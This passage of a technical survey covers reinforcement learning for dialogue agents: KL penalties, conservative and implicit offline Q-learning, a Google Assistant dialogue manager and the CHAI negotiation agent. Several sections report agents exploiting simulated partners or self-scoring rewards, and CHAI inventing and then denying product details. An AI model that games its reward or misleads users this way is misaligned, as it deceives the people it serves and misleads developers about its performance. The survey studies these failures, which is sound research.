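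If $\eta$ is 0.99, the reference model moves one percent of the way each time. The penalty therefore discourages sudden changes, including those caused by noise in the rewards. The English score started and ended at 32.6, and the German score rose from 18.0 to 29.8.

The same researchers reran the older methods, and their results changed the picture of how serious drift is. The table gives changes in BLEU from the start of the game:

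| Study | Remedy | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | None | −14.8 | +8.2 |
| | Language model | −3.6 | +11.4 |
| | Language model and images | −2.4 | +11.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | None | −14.9 | +11.4 |
| | Seeded iterated learning | 0 | +12.6 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | None | −2.6 | +12.3 |
| | Language model | −1.1 | +12.2 |
| | Added imitation | +0.3 | +10.5 |
| | Seeded iterated learning | −4.9 | +6.3 |
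| | KL penalty, moving reference | 0 | +11.8 |

(Lu and colleagues' own text gives the drop without a remedy as 10.2 points. The 14.9 comes from the later comparison.)

Without a remedy, the English score fell by only 2.6 points in the 2022 experiments, compared with nearly 15 in the earlier ones. Noukhovitch and colleagues think the earlier researchers kept training after the German score had levelled off, which added little besides drift. They chose learning rates so that every method peaked at around 40,000 updates. They also started from better translators and calculated BLEU differently, so the studies are not directly comparable. Seeded iterated learning did worse than no remedy. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with its inventors for many months but could not reproduce the central finding, that a student improves on its teacher.

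They also pointed out that a booking system has to understand people as well as write to them. When they gave the second translator correct English instead of its partner's English, its German stayed good with every method, so it had adapted to odd English without forgetting ordinary English.

A year later, some of the same researchers found more drift. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the game for 50,000 updates. Without a remedy, the English score ended at 29.6, compared with 36.3 for a frozen translator. An ordinary KL penalty raised it only to 30.8. Adding imitation raised it to 35.2 but lowered the German score by one point. Their new method periodically resets the translator to an average of its recent versions, and resets that average to the original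 model. It kept the English score at 36.3 and came within 0.3 points of the best German score. They conclude that every existing method fails if training goes on long enough, which is why developers stop early.

### What a KL penalty does to a bargaining tactic

The KL penalty became the standard remedy for language models trained by reinforcement learning, usually with the original model as a fixed reference. For a single choice, the agent maximises its average reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model:

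$$F(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The best policy has an exact formula. Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms under one logarithm gives

$$F(\pi) = -\beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

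$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back gives

$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It takes the reference model's probability for each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. (In a longer conversation the same form holds at every turn, with the reward replaced by the total value to come, less future penalties.)

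For two actions, $Z$ cancels and only the odds matter:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The negotiating agent from earlier can either repeat its demand or compromise. Repeating earns 7.2 points in training and compromising earns 5.7, but with people the scores are 4.0 and 5.4. If the reference model repeats its demand one time in ten, the odds of repeating are 1 to 9. With $\beta = 1$, the 1.5-point advantage in training multiplies those odds by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, so the agent repeats itself 33 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is $e^3$, or about 20, and the agent repeats itself 69 percent of the time.

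| Policy | Repeats the demand | Return in training | Return with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 5.85 | 5.26 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 33% | 6.20 | 4.93 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 69% | 6.74 | 4.43 |
| No penalty | 100% | 7.20 | 4.00 |

The penalty limits the damage, but every trained agent does worse with people than the reference model. A developer who sees only the training returns would choose the weakest penalty. The formula also doesn't account for how people react, so a tactic that earned 1.5 points more from people, and that the reference model used as rarely as the exploit, would also appear 33 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$. A stronger penalty suppresses the useful tactic as well as the exploit.

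The penalty suppresses garbled language much more effectively than exploits in fluent, ordinary sentences. Suppose a meaningless phrase also earned 7.2 points from the simulator, and the reference model would produce it once in a million times. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy uses that phrase about seven times in a million, but still repeats its demand in 69 percent of games. The penalty for always using the phrase would be 6.9 points, while the penalty for always repeating the demand is only 1.15, because people do sometimes repeat themselves.

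A moving reference gives even less protection in the long run. If the developer replaces the reference model with the new optimum and trains again, the exponential factor applies a second time. At $\beta = 1$, the agent repeats its demand in 33 percent of games after one round, 69 percent after two and 91 percent after three. The moving average in the 2022 study changes gradually, but it also limits only how fast the agent departs from its starting point, not how far. The 2023 method addresses this problem by periodically returning to the original model.

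Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game shows the same pattern with human listeners. On the harder pairs of pictures, the captioning model succeeded 77 percent of the time with the listener it trained with and 78 percent with people. The speaker trained with a KL penalty dropped from 79 percent to 69 percent with people, and the speaker trained without one dropped from 82 to 62. The penalty recovered less than half of the success with people that reward training had lost, even though it removed nearly all of the structural drift.

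A small divergence also does not show that an agent is safe. Tabacof and Joglekar's overfitted contract seller stayed closer to its starting model than their largest seller, which transferred well. A divergence limit set between the two would have kept the overfitted seller and rejected the better negotiator.

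## Learning from recorded conversations with conservative value estimates

A KL penalty limits how far an agent departs from human conversation, but the agent still trains with a simulated user and can exploit it. Offline reinforcement learning replaces the simulated user with a fixed set of recorded conversations, so every reply in the training data can come from a real person. However, the agent still has to estimate the value of utterances that nobody tried in the recordings, using a learned Q-function. Training can exploit errors in the Q-function much as it exploits errors in a simulator.

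### How the maximum picks out errors

Each recorded turn supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ for the Q-learning target introduced earlier:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The reward and the user's reply come from the recording, but $a'$ ranges over everything the agent could say next, including utterances that never appear in the data. The network can only extrapolate the values of those utterances, and some of its estimates are too high. The maximum tends to select these overestimates.

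In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the overrated utterance, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent never gets this correction. The inflated value enters the target for the previous step, then the one before that, and the errors accumulate. In one experiment with a simulated running robot, performance improved at first and then collapsed as training continued. Adding more data did not generally prevent the collapse.

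A large vocabulary makes the problem worse. Suppose every possible next action is really worth 5 points, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate averages about 6.5 with ten actions and about 9 with 20,000. If each step adds this 4-point error and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the overestimate approaches 36 points in a long conversation. These figures are only an illustration, because a real network's errors are not independent. But 20,000 actions is realistic for an agent that treats each word as an action, and such an agent also takes many steps to write one message.

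The Q-function does have one advantage over a simulator. Its worst errors tend to involve utterances that are rare or absent in the recordings, and a developer can estimate which utterances those are. The main remedies therefore either keep the agent close to familiar language or lower the estimated values of unfamiliar utterances. (The negotiation system CHAI and a method called implicit Q-learning, which came later, address the same problem.)

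### Staying close to a language model

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the first approach to open-ended chat. The researchers built a website where people could talk to more than 40 neural chatbots, and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), had 45,179 pairs left after the researchers removed profanity and invalid messages. The chatbot they trained was a recurrent network that had already learned English from film dialogue and Reddit conversations.

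Their method, Way Off-Policy learning, has two main parts. The first, *KL-control*, is the KL penalty described earlier, with the pretrained language model $p$ as the reference and a constant $c$ that sets the balance between reward and penalty. At the level of words, it replaces the reward for word $a$ with

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The second term favours words to which the language model assigns high probability. The third discourages the agent from concentrating all its probability on a few words. A language model works better here than a model fitted to the chat recordings because it was trained on far more text.

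One version, called $\Psi$-learning, also changes the maximum in the Q-learning target. If $G(s,a)$ is the value of a word before adding the language model's term for that word, the update becomes

$$G(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s')\, e^{G(s',a')}$$

The logarithm of the sum is a soft maximum that weights each word by its probability under the language model. A word that the model would produce once in a million times needs an estimate about 14 units above the others to affect the target as much as all of them together. The resulting policy has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum derived earlier, so it also offers little protection against a bad tactic expressed in ordinary English.

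The second part is a pessimistic target based on *dropout*, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The researchers run the target network $M$ times with a different random pattern $d_i$ each time, and keep the lowest estimate:

$$Q(s',a') = \min_{i=1,\dots,M} Q(s',a';d_i)$$

They used five runs and took the lowest of the five estimates as each word's value. If the estimates for a familiar word are 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, its value is 4.8, slightly below the average of 5.0. If the estimates for an unfamiliar word are 2, 4, 6, 9 and 11, its value is 2, well below the average of 6.4. This works only when the runs disagree, because if all five overestimate a word by the same amount, the minimum is also too high.

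### What the chatbots learned to do

The researchers had no task to score, so they built rewards from the text of the conversations. In 2020 they compared about 30 candidate measures with the votes that users had given to individual replies, and kept eight that were higher for replies people liked:

| What earned the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's reply | 0.10 |
| Laughter in the user's reply, such as "ha" or "lol" | 0.10 |
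| Similarity in meaning between the two sides' messages | 0.15 |
| Words shared by the two sides' messages | 0.15 |
| A question from the chatbot | 0.10 |
| Positive sentiment in the chatbot's message | 0.10 |
| Little repetition across the chatbot's messages | 0.15 |
| Little repetition within a message | 0.15 |

Several of these rewards depend only on what the chatbot writes, so it can earn them without pleasing the user. The chatbot trained with plain Q-learning asked a question and used the maximum of 30 words in every message. It produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The chatbots trained with KL-control wrote more plausible English and became polite and cheerful.

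In the 2020 test, 80 crowd workers talked to the chatbots and rated their quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales. The table gives the total and the diversity rating. The last column combines the favourable signals in users' messages, with zero as the average.

| Chatbot | Total rating | Diversity | Favourable user signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 4.1 | −0.04 |
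| Plain Q-learning | 8.7 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with dropout minimum | 9.4 | 1.6 | −0.12 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.2 | 3.2 | −0.20 |
| KL-control with Q-learning | 12.2 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| KL-control with $\Psi$-learning | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.25 |

(Batch-constrained Q-learning, an earlier method, draws candidate words from the language model and picks the one with the highest Q-value.)

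KL-control made the largest difference, raising the total by 3.5 points over plain Q-learning. The chatbots that used it were significantly better than the other offline methods as a group. The soft maximum drew more favourable signals from users but no better ratings. The dropout minimum added only 0.7 points, less than the margin of error. Jaques and colleagues credit it with a modest improvement in fluency, but fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15 in their own ratings. In the 2019 study, with 90 raters, the five ratings total about 10.9 without the minimum and 11.1 with it.

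Every chatbot in the table that had gone through reinforcement learning received lower ratings than the language model it started from. The ones with KL-control drew more positive sentiment and laughter from new users, which is what they were rewarded for, but people also found them repetitive. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the chatbots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the recordings. They also acknowledge that their rewards probably do not cover everything that makes a conversation good. Pessimism about unfamiliar words cannot fix an incomplete reward. When the researchers trained a chatbot only to avoid repetition, its total rose to 15.5, well within the margin of error of the language model's 16.0.

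### Lowering the value of unfamiliar utterances

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the Q-function instead of penalising the policy. Their method trains it to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

$D$ is the recorded data, $y$ is the usual target, and $\mu$ is the distribution of utterances the agent would currently choose. The first term pushes down the values of those utterances, and the second pushes up the values of what speakers said in the recordings. If an utterance is equally common in both, the two effects cancel. The last term keeps the estimates consistent with the recorded rewards. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

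In practice, $\mu$ usually gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The first term then becomes $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which depends mostly on the highest estimates. Minimizing this term therefore mainly lowers the estimates for the actions that the maximum would have selected.

If the Q-function is a simple table with one entry for each situation and utterance, the correction has an exact form. Let $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ be the share of recorded speakers who chose $a$ in situation $s$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

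$$\alpha\,\mu(a \mid s) - \alpha\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s) + \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - y\big) = 0$$

and therefore

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Take the negotiator that can repeat its demand or compromise. With people, these tactics are worth 4.0 and 5.4 points. Suppose that thin data, or errors passed back from later turns, have led the Q-function to estimate them at 7.2 and 5.7. Recorded negotiators repeated their demand one time in ten, while the agent now does so nine times in ten. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the corrected values are:

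| | Repeat the demand | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Agent's probability, $\mu$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Recorded probability, $\pi_\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correction | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| Corrected estimate | 5.6 | 5.9 |

After the correction, the better tactic has the higher estimated value. Both estimates are still too high, however, and the one for compromise is slightly less accurate than before.

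### When the estimate is a lower bound

Kumar and colleagues prove that their method can keep the estimated value of a whole policy below its true value. For a single decision, with $\mu$ equal to the policy $\pi$ under evaluation, their result simplifies to

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s) \le V^{\pi}(s) - \alpha \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} + \text{sampling error}$$

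The sum is the *chi-squared divergence* of the policy from the recorded behaviour, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. In a longer conversation, both the penalty and the sampling error accumulate over turns. If the penalty is larger than the sampling error, the agent should perform at least as well in use as estimated.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The constant $\alpha$ must be large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The required value falls as the data grow.
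- The recordings must give some probability to every action the agent might choose, which is unrealistic for whole sentences.
- While the agent is still learning, its policy must change slowly compared with the Q-function.
- The proofs cover tables, linear models and some simplified neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

The bound also applies to the policy's average value, not to each utterance. A version without the second term in the loss gives a bound for every utterance, but it underestimates values much more. In the bargaining example, the agent that repeats its demand nine times in ten has an estimated value of 7.05 and a true value of 4.14. The divergence is 7.11, so $\alpha$ has to be at least 0.41 to bring the estimate below the true value. At 0.2, the ranking was already right, but the estimate was still 5.6.

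The researchers checked the bound on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. Their method's estimates were 7 to 43 points below the true values. They also tried taking the lowest estimate from 20 separately trained Q-functions, which is similar to the dropout minimum. Those estimates were 2,470 to 885,000 points too high. This helps explain why the minimum helped the chatbots so little, although none of these experiments involved dialogue.

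### How pessimism turns into imitation

The correction in the bargaining example is only a single update. Once the agent begins to compromise, $\mu$ for repetition falls, and so does the penalty. Kumar and colleagues show that if $\mu$ always matches the current policy, the best policy maximises its estimated return minus $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence. If $x$ is the probability of repeating the demand, the agent maximises

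$$5.7 + 1.5x - \alpha\,\frac{(x - 0.1)^2}{0.09}$$

The solution is $x = 0.1 + 0.0675/\alpha$, capped at 1. The next table shows what this policy earns if the estimates are wrong, as in the example, and if they are right.

| $\alpha$ | Repeats the demand | Return if the estimates are wrong | Return if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 4.00 | 7.20 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 4.32 | 6.86 |
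| 0.2 | 44% | 4.79 | 6.36 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 5.07 | 6.05 |
| Imitation | 10% | 5.26 | 5.85 |

As $\alpha$ grows, the agent's behaviour approaches the recorded behaviour. Like a KL penalty, a larger $\alpha$ suppresses good but rare tactics along with bad ones.

The chi-squared penalty is also much larger than a KL penalty for rare choices. A policy that always chooses an utterance that recorded speakers used one time in ten has a KL divergence of 2.3 and a chi-squared divergence of 9. If they used it one time in a thousand, the divergences are 6.9 and 999.

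Levine and colleagues describe an alternative, a *support constraint*, which allows any action that appears often enough in the data, however common it is beyond that. They illustrate it with a corridor in which the recorded agent usually walks left but the goal is to the right. A limit on the divergence makes the new agent walk left too often, while a support constraint lets it go straight to the goal. A support constraint could likewise let a booking agent always ask a useful question that recorded clerks asked only occasionally. It would also let a negotiator always repeat its demand, so the estimated value of repeating it would have to be reliable.

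### A dialogue manager in Google Assistant

In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) tested conservative Q-learning with users of Google Assistant. Their system talks about animals. Separate programs propose facts, sounds, quizzes and questions, and a *dialogue manager* chooses among them, adding one utterance at a time until the reply is complete. The manager compares at most about 30 candidates at each step, compared with 20,000 words for the chatbots, so choosing the highest value estimate gives it far fewer chances to pick an overestimate. The candidates are also readable sentences, which rules out garbled language.

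A dozen paid raters produced about 20,000 conversations with an earlier version of the system and scored each utterance from −3 to 7. These scores became the rewards. The researchers trained eight managers, which differed in three ways. Some encoded the conversation with a recurrent network and others with a transformer. Some took the maximum in the Q-learning target over the available candidates, and others over the whole space of sentence representations, including points that match no candidate. Four of the eight had the conservative term, and one of these four, the "end-to-end" manager, trained its language encoder together with its Q-function.

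Raters then held 200 conversations with each manager. In December 2021 and January 2022, the researchers also randomly assigned Assistant users to one of the eight managers or to a transformer trained by supervised learning. The table shows changes relative to this supervised transformer, which raters gave a score of 5.67.

| Manager | Raters' score | Conversation length | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
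|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, recurrent | 5.17 | +30% | +32% | −18% |
| The same, conservative | 6.48 | +3.6% | +42% | −7% |
| Candidates, transformer | 5.71 | +23% | +9.7% | +8.6% |
| The same, conservative | 5.58 | +19% | +0.4% | −7.7% |
| Whole space, recurrent | 6.04 | +14% | −20% | +1% |
| Whole space, transformer | 5.86 | +18% | +6.8% | −14% |
| The same, conservative | 5.46 | +8.9% | +5.8% | +15% |
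| End-to-end, conservative | 6.53 | −0.7% | −6% | +27% |

The manager that raters scored lowest, which had no conservative term, had the longest conversations with users, and Google deployed it. Raters liked the end-to-end manager best, but it did slightly worse than the supervised one with real users. Cohen and colleagues suggest that raters judge the immediate quality of each reply, while users respond to where the conversation is going. The deployed manager ended 20 percent more of its turns with a question and drew on 26 percent more content sources per conversation.

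In all three pairs, the conservative version changed conversation length less than its counterpart did. The researchers describe the conservative versions as closer to the supervised manager, as the theory predicts. The comparison is confounded because the candidate-based managers without the conservative term also used a higher discount factor (0.95 against 0.9), which gives more weight to later turns.

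Whether the deployed manager was the best depends on the measure. The conservative version of the same design had the largest increase in positive feedback, but its users gave 20 percent fewer cooperative answers to its questions. With the deployed manager, cooperative answers rose by 8 percent and uncooperative ones by 112 percent. The researchers attribute this to the manager taking more risks with its questions, and note that users often carried on talking afterwards. The reward may also partly explain the longer conversations, because the scores were mostly positive and an agent that maximises their sum can gain by keeping the conversation going.

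This experiment shows that offline reinforcement learning can improve a deployed dialogue agent on measures taken from real users, but it gives little support for conservative value estimates in particular. The short list of readable candidates probably already prevented much of the overestimation that the conservative term is meant to correct.

### What the recordings must contain

An offline agent cannot discover a good tactic that is missing from its data. Levine and colleagues assume that the recordings cover enough high-reward behaviour, and say they know of no useful test that would guarantee it. A developer could therefore train on thousands of failed negotiations without knowing whether they contain the tactics needed for a successful one.

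However, Q-learning can combine a good opening from one recorded conversation with a good ending from another if some situation connects them, so no single conversation has to be good throughout. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to cross a maze by joining parts of recorded routes. On two medium-sized mazes, imitation scored 0 on both, while conservative Q-learning scored 61 and 54 out of roughly 100.

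Poor behaviour in the data can both help and hurt learning. Jaques and colleagues found that plain Q-learning failed on a pole-balancing task when all the examples came from an expert, because the data had no examples of what happens after a bad move. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated robots as the share of random behaviour in the data increased. The method's penalty keeps the agent near the average recorded behaviour, which random actions make worse.

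Even with suitable data, the developer has to decide how strong the penalty should be and when to stop training. Held-out examples can settle such questions in supervised learning, but held-out conversations are much less useful because they don't show how people would have answered a new policy. Kumar and colleagues list a reliable stopping rule among the open problems. Jaques and colleagues chose among three stopping points for each chatbot by talking to the resulting versions themselves, and they chose the reward weights in a similar way.

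Before the live test, Cohen and colleagues tried to estimate each manager's performance from the recordings by reweighting recorded turns to match the new policy. Among the four managers with recurrent encoders and comparable estimates, the one they later deployed scored lowest, at 5.13. The supervised manager scored 5.28, and the conservative version of the deployed one scored 5.51. The margins of error were about 0.4 to 0.5, so the estimates could not reliably rank the managers, and only the test with real users showed which one held the longest conversations.

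## Conservative offline training in negotiation and task dialogue

The dialogue manager in Google Assistant chose from a short list of ready-made sentences, so it had few value estimates to get wrong. A negotiation agent needs candidate replies that fit the other side's latest proposal. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write the candidates and a Q-function learned from human bargaining to choose among them.

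### How CHAI chooses what to say

CHAI plays the seller in CraigslistBargain. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the dataset's human dialogues, with a placeholder in place of every price. At each turn the agent takes three steps:

1. The language model drafts five messages, and the program separately samples five prices.
2. The Q-function scores all 25 combinations of message and price.
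3. The program draws one combination at random, with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$.

The random draw is there because always taking the highest score made the agent's messages too uniform.

If the buyer accepts, the reward is 10 times the sale price as a fraction of the listing price. If the buyer rejects, the reward is −20. These values largely determine how hard the agent should bargain. Suppose a buyer would certainly pay 70 percent of the listing price, for a reward of 7. If the buyer would accept 90 percent with probability $p$, the average reward for asking for it is $9p - 20(1-p)$. This is more than 7 only if $p$ is above 93 percent. Without the rejection penalty, the threshold would be 78 percent. The reward therefore discourages the stubbornness that made earlier agents lose deals, whatever the learning method.

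Verma and colleagues built three variants, which differ in how they train the Q-function. The simplest, *CHAI-prop*, changes only the maximum in the Q-learning target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{i=1,\dots,N} Q(s', a_i), \qquad a_i \text{ proposed by the language model}$$

The maximum now runs over a few human-like messages, paired with prices between 70 and 100 percent of the previous offer, roughly the range human sellers used. This directly reduces overestimation. In the earlier illustration, the highest of 20,000 estimates was about 4 points too high on average, whereas the highest of five would be only about 1.2 points too high.

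*CHAI-CQL* keeps the proposals and adds the conservative Q-learning loss. *CHAI-BRAC*, named after the earlier behaviour-regularised actor-critic method, trains a network to propose prices, with a KL penalty for departing from the prices in the recordings. It also averages over proposals instead of taking the maximum.

### Five simulated buyers

Although the recordings came from people, most of the testing was against programs. All five test buyers are versions of He and colleagues' dialogue-act agents. One follows the hand-written rule that splits the difference between the two sides' proposals, and a "stingy" version concedes only a quarter of the difference. The other three were trained by reinforcement learning with the utility, fairness and length rewards. Each seller negotiated 200 times with each buyer. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a sale. Revenue is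 the average price as a fraction of the listing price, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Seller | Splits the difference | Stingy | Utility | Fairness | Length | Average | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI-prop | 61.5 | 57.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 92.5 | 81.9 | 0.65 |
| CHAI-CQL | 74.0 | 77.5 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 94.5 | 88.7 | 0.67 |
| CHAI-BRAC | 62.0 | 47.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 0.65 |
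| Language model alone | 48.5 | 51.5 | 20.5 | 25.5 | 18.5 | 32.9 | 0.21 |
| He and colleagues, utility | 1.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 42.4 | 0.42 |
| He and colleagues, fairness | 84.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 0.54 |
| He and colleagues, length | 53.0 | 49.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 0.66 |

The utility-trained seller in He et al. got the full listing price from two of the five buyers every time and almost nothing from the other three. A developer who tested it with only one buyer could have judged it perfect or useless, depending on which buyer they used.

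Most of CHAI's improvement came from using a Q-function to choose among human-like proposals. This raised the sale rate by 49 points and revenue by 0.44 over the language model alone, while the conservative loss added another 7 points and 0.02. Verma and colleagues conclude that the form of the offline penalty matters far less than combining a language model with a Q-function. The results fit that reading, but every variant used proposals, so the experiments don't show how badly Q-learning would have done without them. The researchers also did not separate the effect of the Q-function from that of the price range.

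The conservative loss made a clear difference with the stingy buyer, though the averages don't show it. It raised the sale rate from 57.5 to 77.5 percent and revenue from 0.39 to 0.49, a gain of about three standard errors. The three trained buyers accepted nearly everything CHAI proposed, which left little room for improvement.

The choice of those three buyers also favors CHAI in comparisons with other sellers. He and colleagues' fairness-trained seller earned 0.70 and 0.59 with the two hand-written buyers, more than any version of CHAI. That seller's average is lower mainly because it never made a deal with the fairness-trained buyer, so a different set of buyers could have reversed the ranking.

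Changing the reward had a larger effect than changing the variant. In a separate test of 50 negotiations with the buyer that splits the difference, a version of CHAI rewarded only for price sold in 34 percent of cases and earned 0.29. The version with the standard rejection penalty sold in 66 percent and earned 0.51, and one with a larger penalty sold in 90 percent and earned 0.68. The price-only version earned the least revenue, even though it was trained only to maximise revenue. Its Q-function may have overestimated how much buyers would pay, or the human buyers in the recordings may have been easier to persuade than this program. Under either explanation, the rejection penalty was a correction that the designers set by hand.

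### CHAI with people

Sixteen volunteers negotiated twice with each of three agents and rated the conversations from 1 to 5 on four scales. CHAI-prop scored 15.8 out of 20, the language model alone 12.8, and He and colleagues' utility-trained agent 11.3. The largest differences were in coherence and human-likeness, while CHAI-prop and the plain language model were about equally fluent. Verma and colleagues also recorded prices and acceptances but report only the ratings. The volunteers did not negotiate with the conservative variant, so the study is evidence for combining proposals with a Q-function but does not test conservative value estimates.

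The published conversations suggest that CHAI gave in easily, a weakness the ratings do not measure. It sold a 65-dollar wireless access point for 35 dollars and a couch listed at 80 for 40, and it offered a pair of phone batteries listed at 10 dollars for 4. The buyers of the access point and the batteries kept asking for less, and CHAI accepted the couch buyer's first offer. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens, and in others CHAI got at least 80 percent of the listing price. But the 20-point penalty for a rejection gives the agent an incentive to concede. Repeated demands, which had worked on the simulated partners that earlier agents trained with, also worked on CHAI here.

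CHAI also made things up. It told one buyer that the access point had a small scratch, then denied it a few messages later. It described the couch as several years old and then as brand new. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward gives the agent no incentive to be truthful.

### Implicit language Q-learning

Before training can begin, CHAI needs a language model to write alternative messages for every recorded turn, which took more than 30 hours on one dataset. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate the value of a good next message using only messages that appear in the recordings.

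Their method treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. Besides the Q-function, it learns a value $V(h)$ for the text so far, $h$. The Q-function learns from the target $r + \gamma V(h')$, where $h'$ is the text after the next token, so the target contains no maximum over possible tokens. The value function minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\,\big|\,\omega - \mathbf{1}\{Q(h,a) < V(h)\}\,\big|\;\big(Q(h,a)-V(h)\big)^2\Big]$$

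The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If $\omega$ is 0.5, all errors have the same weight and $V$ is the average value of what recorded speakers did. If $\omega$ is 0.9, a recorded choice better than $V$ counts nine times as much as a worse one, which pulls $V$ towards the best recorded choices. Statisticians call this *expectile regression*.

Suppose one recorded clerk in ten asked a useful question worth 8 points, and the others said something worth 5. The average is 5.3. With $\omega = 0.9$, $V$ is 6.5, and with $\omega = 0.99$ it is about 7.8, close to the true maximum. If the network wrongly assigns 20 points to a sentence that nobody said, $V$ does not change, because the sentence is not in the data.

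When the agent speaks, it adjusts the probabilities of a language model $\pi_\beta$ that imitates the recordings:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid h)\, e^{\lambda\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))}$$

This has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. If two words are equally likely in the recordings and one has a Q-value 0.25 higher, that word becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\lambda = 4$ and 55 times as likely at $\lambda = 16$. A developer can change $\lambda$ without retraining. The language model still gives nonsensical words a small probability, and their Q-values are unreliable, so Snell and colleagues also add the conservative loss.

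The researchers tested the method on Visual Dialogue, a game in which the agent asks questions about a picture it cannot see. The agent loses a point for each turn until another model can identify the picture well enough from the conversation. People played both sides in the recorded dialogues and already asked good questions, so the researchers made the task harder with two other rewards. One subtracts 2 points whenever the answer is exactly "yes" or "no". A stricter one also penalises uninformative answers such as "I can't tell".

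| Training method | Standard reward | Penalty for "yes" or "no" | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitation of the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step value estimates | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Implicit language Q-learning | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

No method improved much on imitation with the standard reward, but the gains were large with the penalties. Most of these gains did not depend on searching for the best recorded choices. The single-step method sets $\omega$ to 0.5, so it estimates how well the recorded speakers did after each word and then favours the better words. It achieved 94 percent of the improvement over imitation with the first penalty and 88 percent with the stricter one.

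The full method should help most when people usually followed up a good opening badly. Suppose ten recorded negotiators used the same opening. Nine followed it up badly and scored 4, and the tenth followed it up well and scored 9. The opening averages 4.5 points, so a single-step method ranks it below another opening that always scored 6. A method that values an opening by its best continuation can assign the first one a 9.

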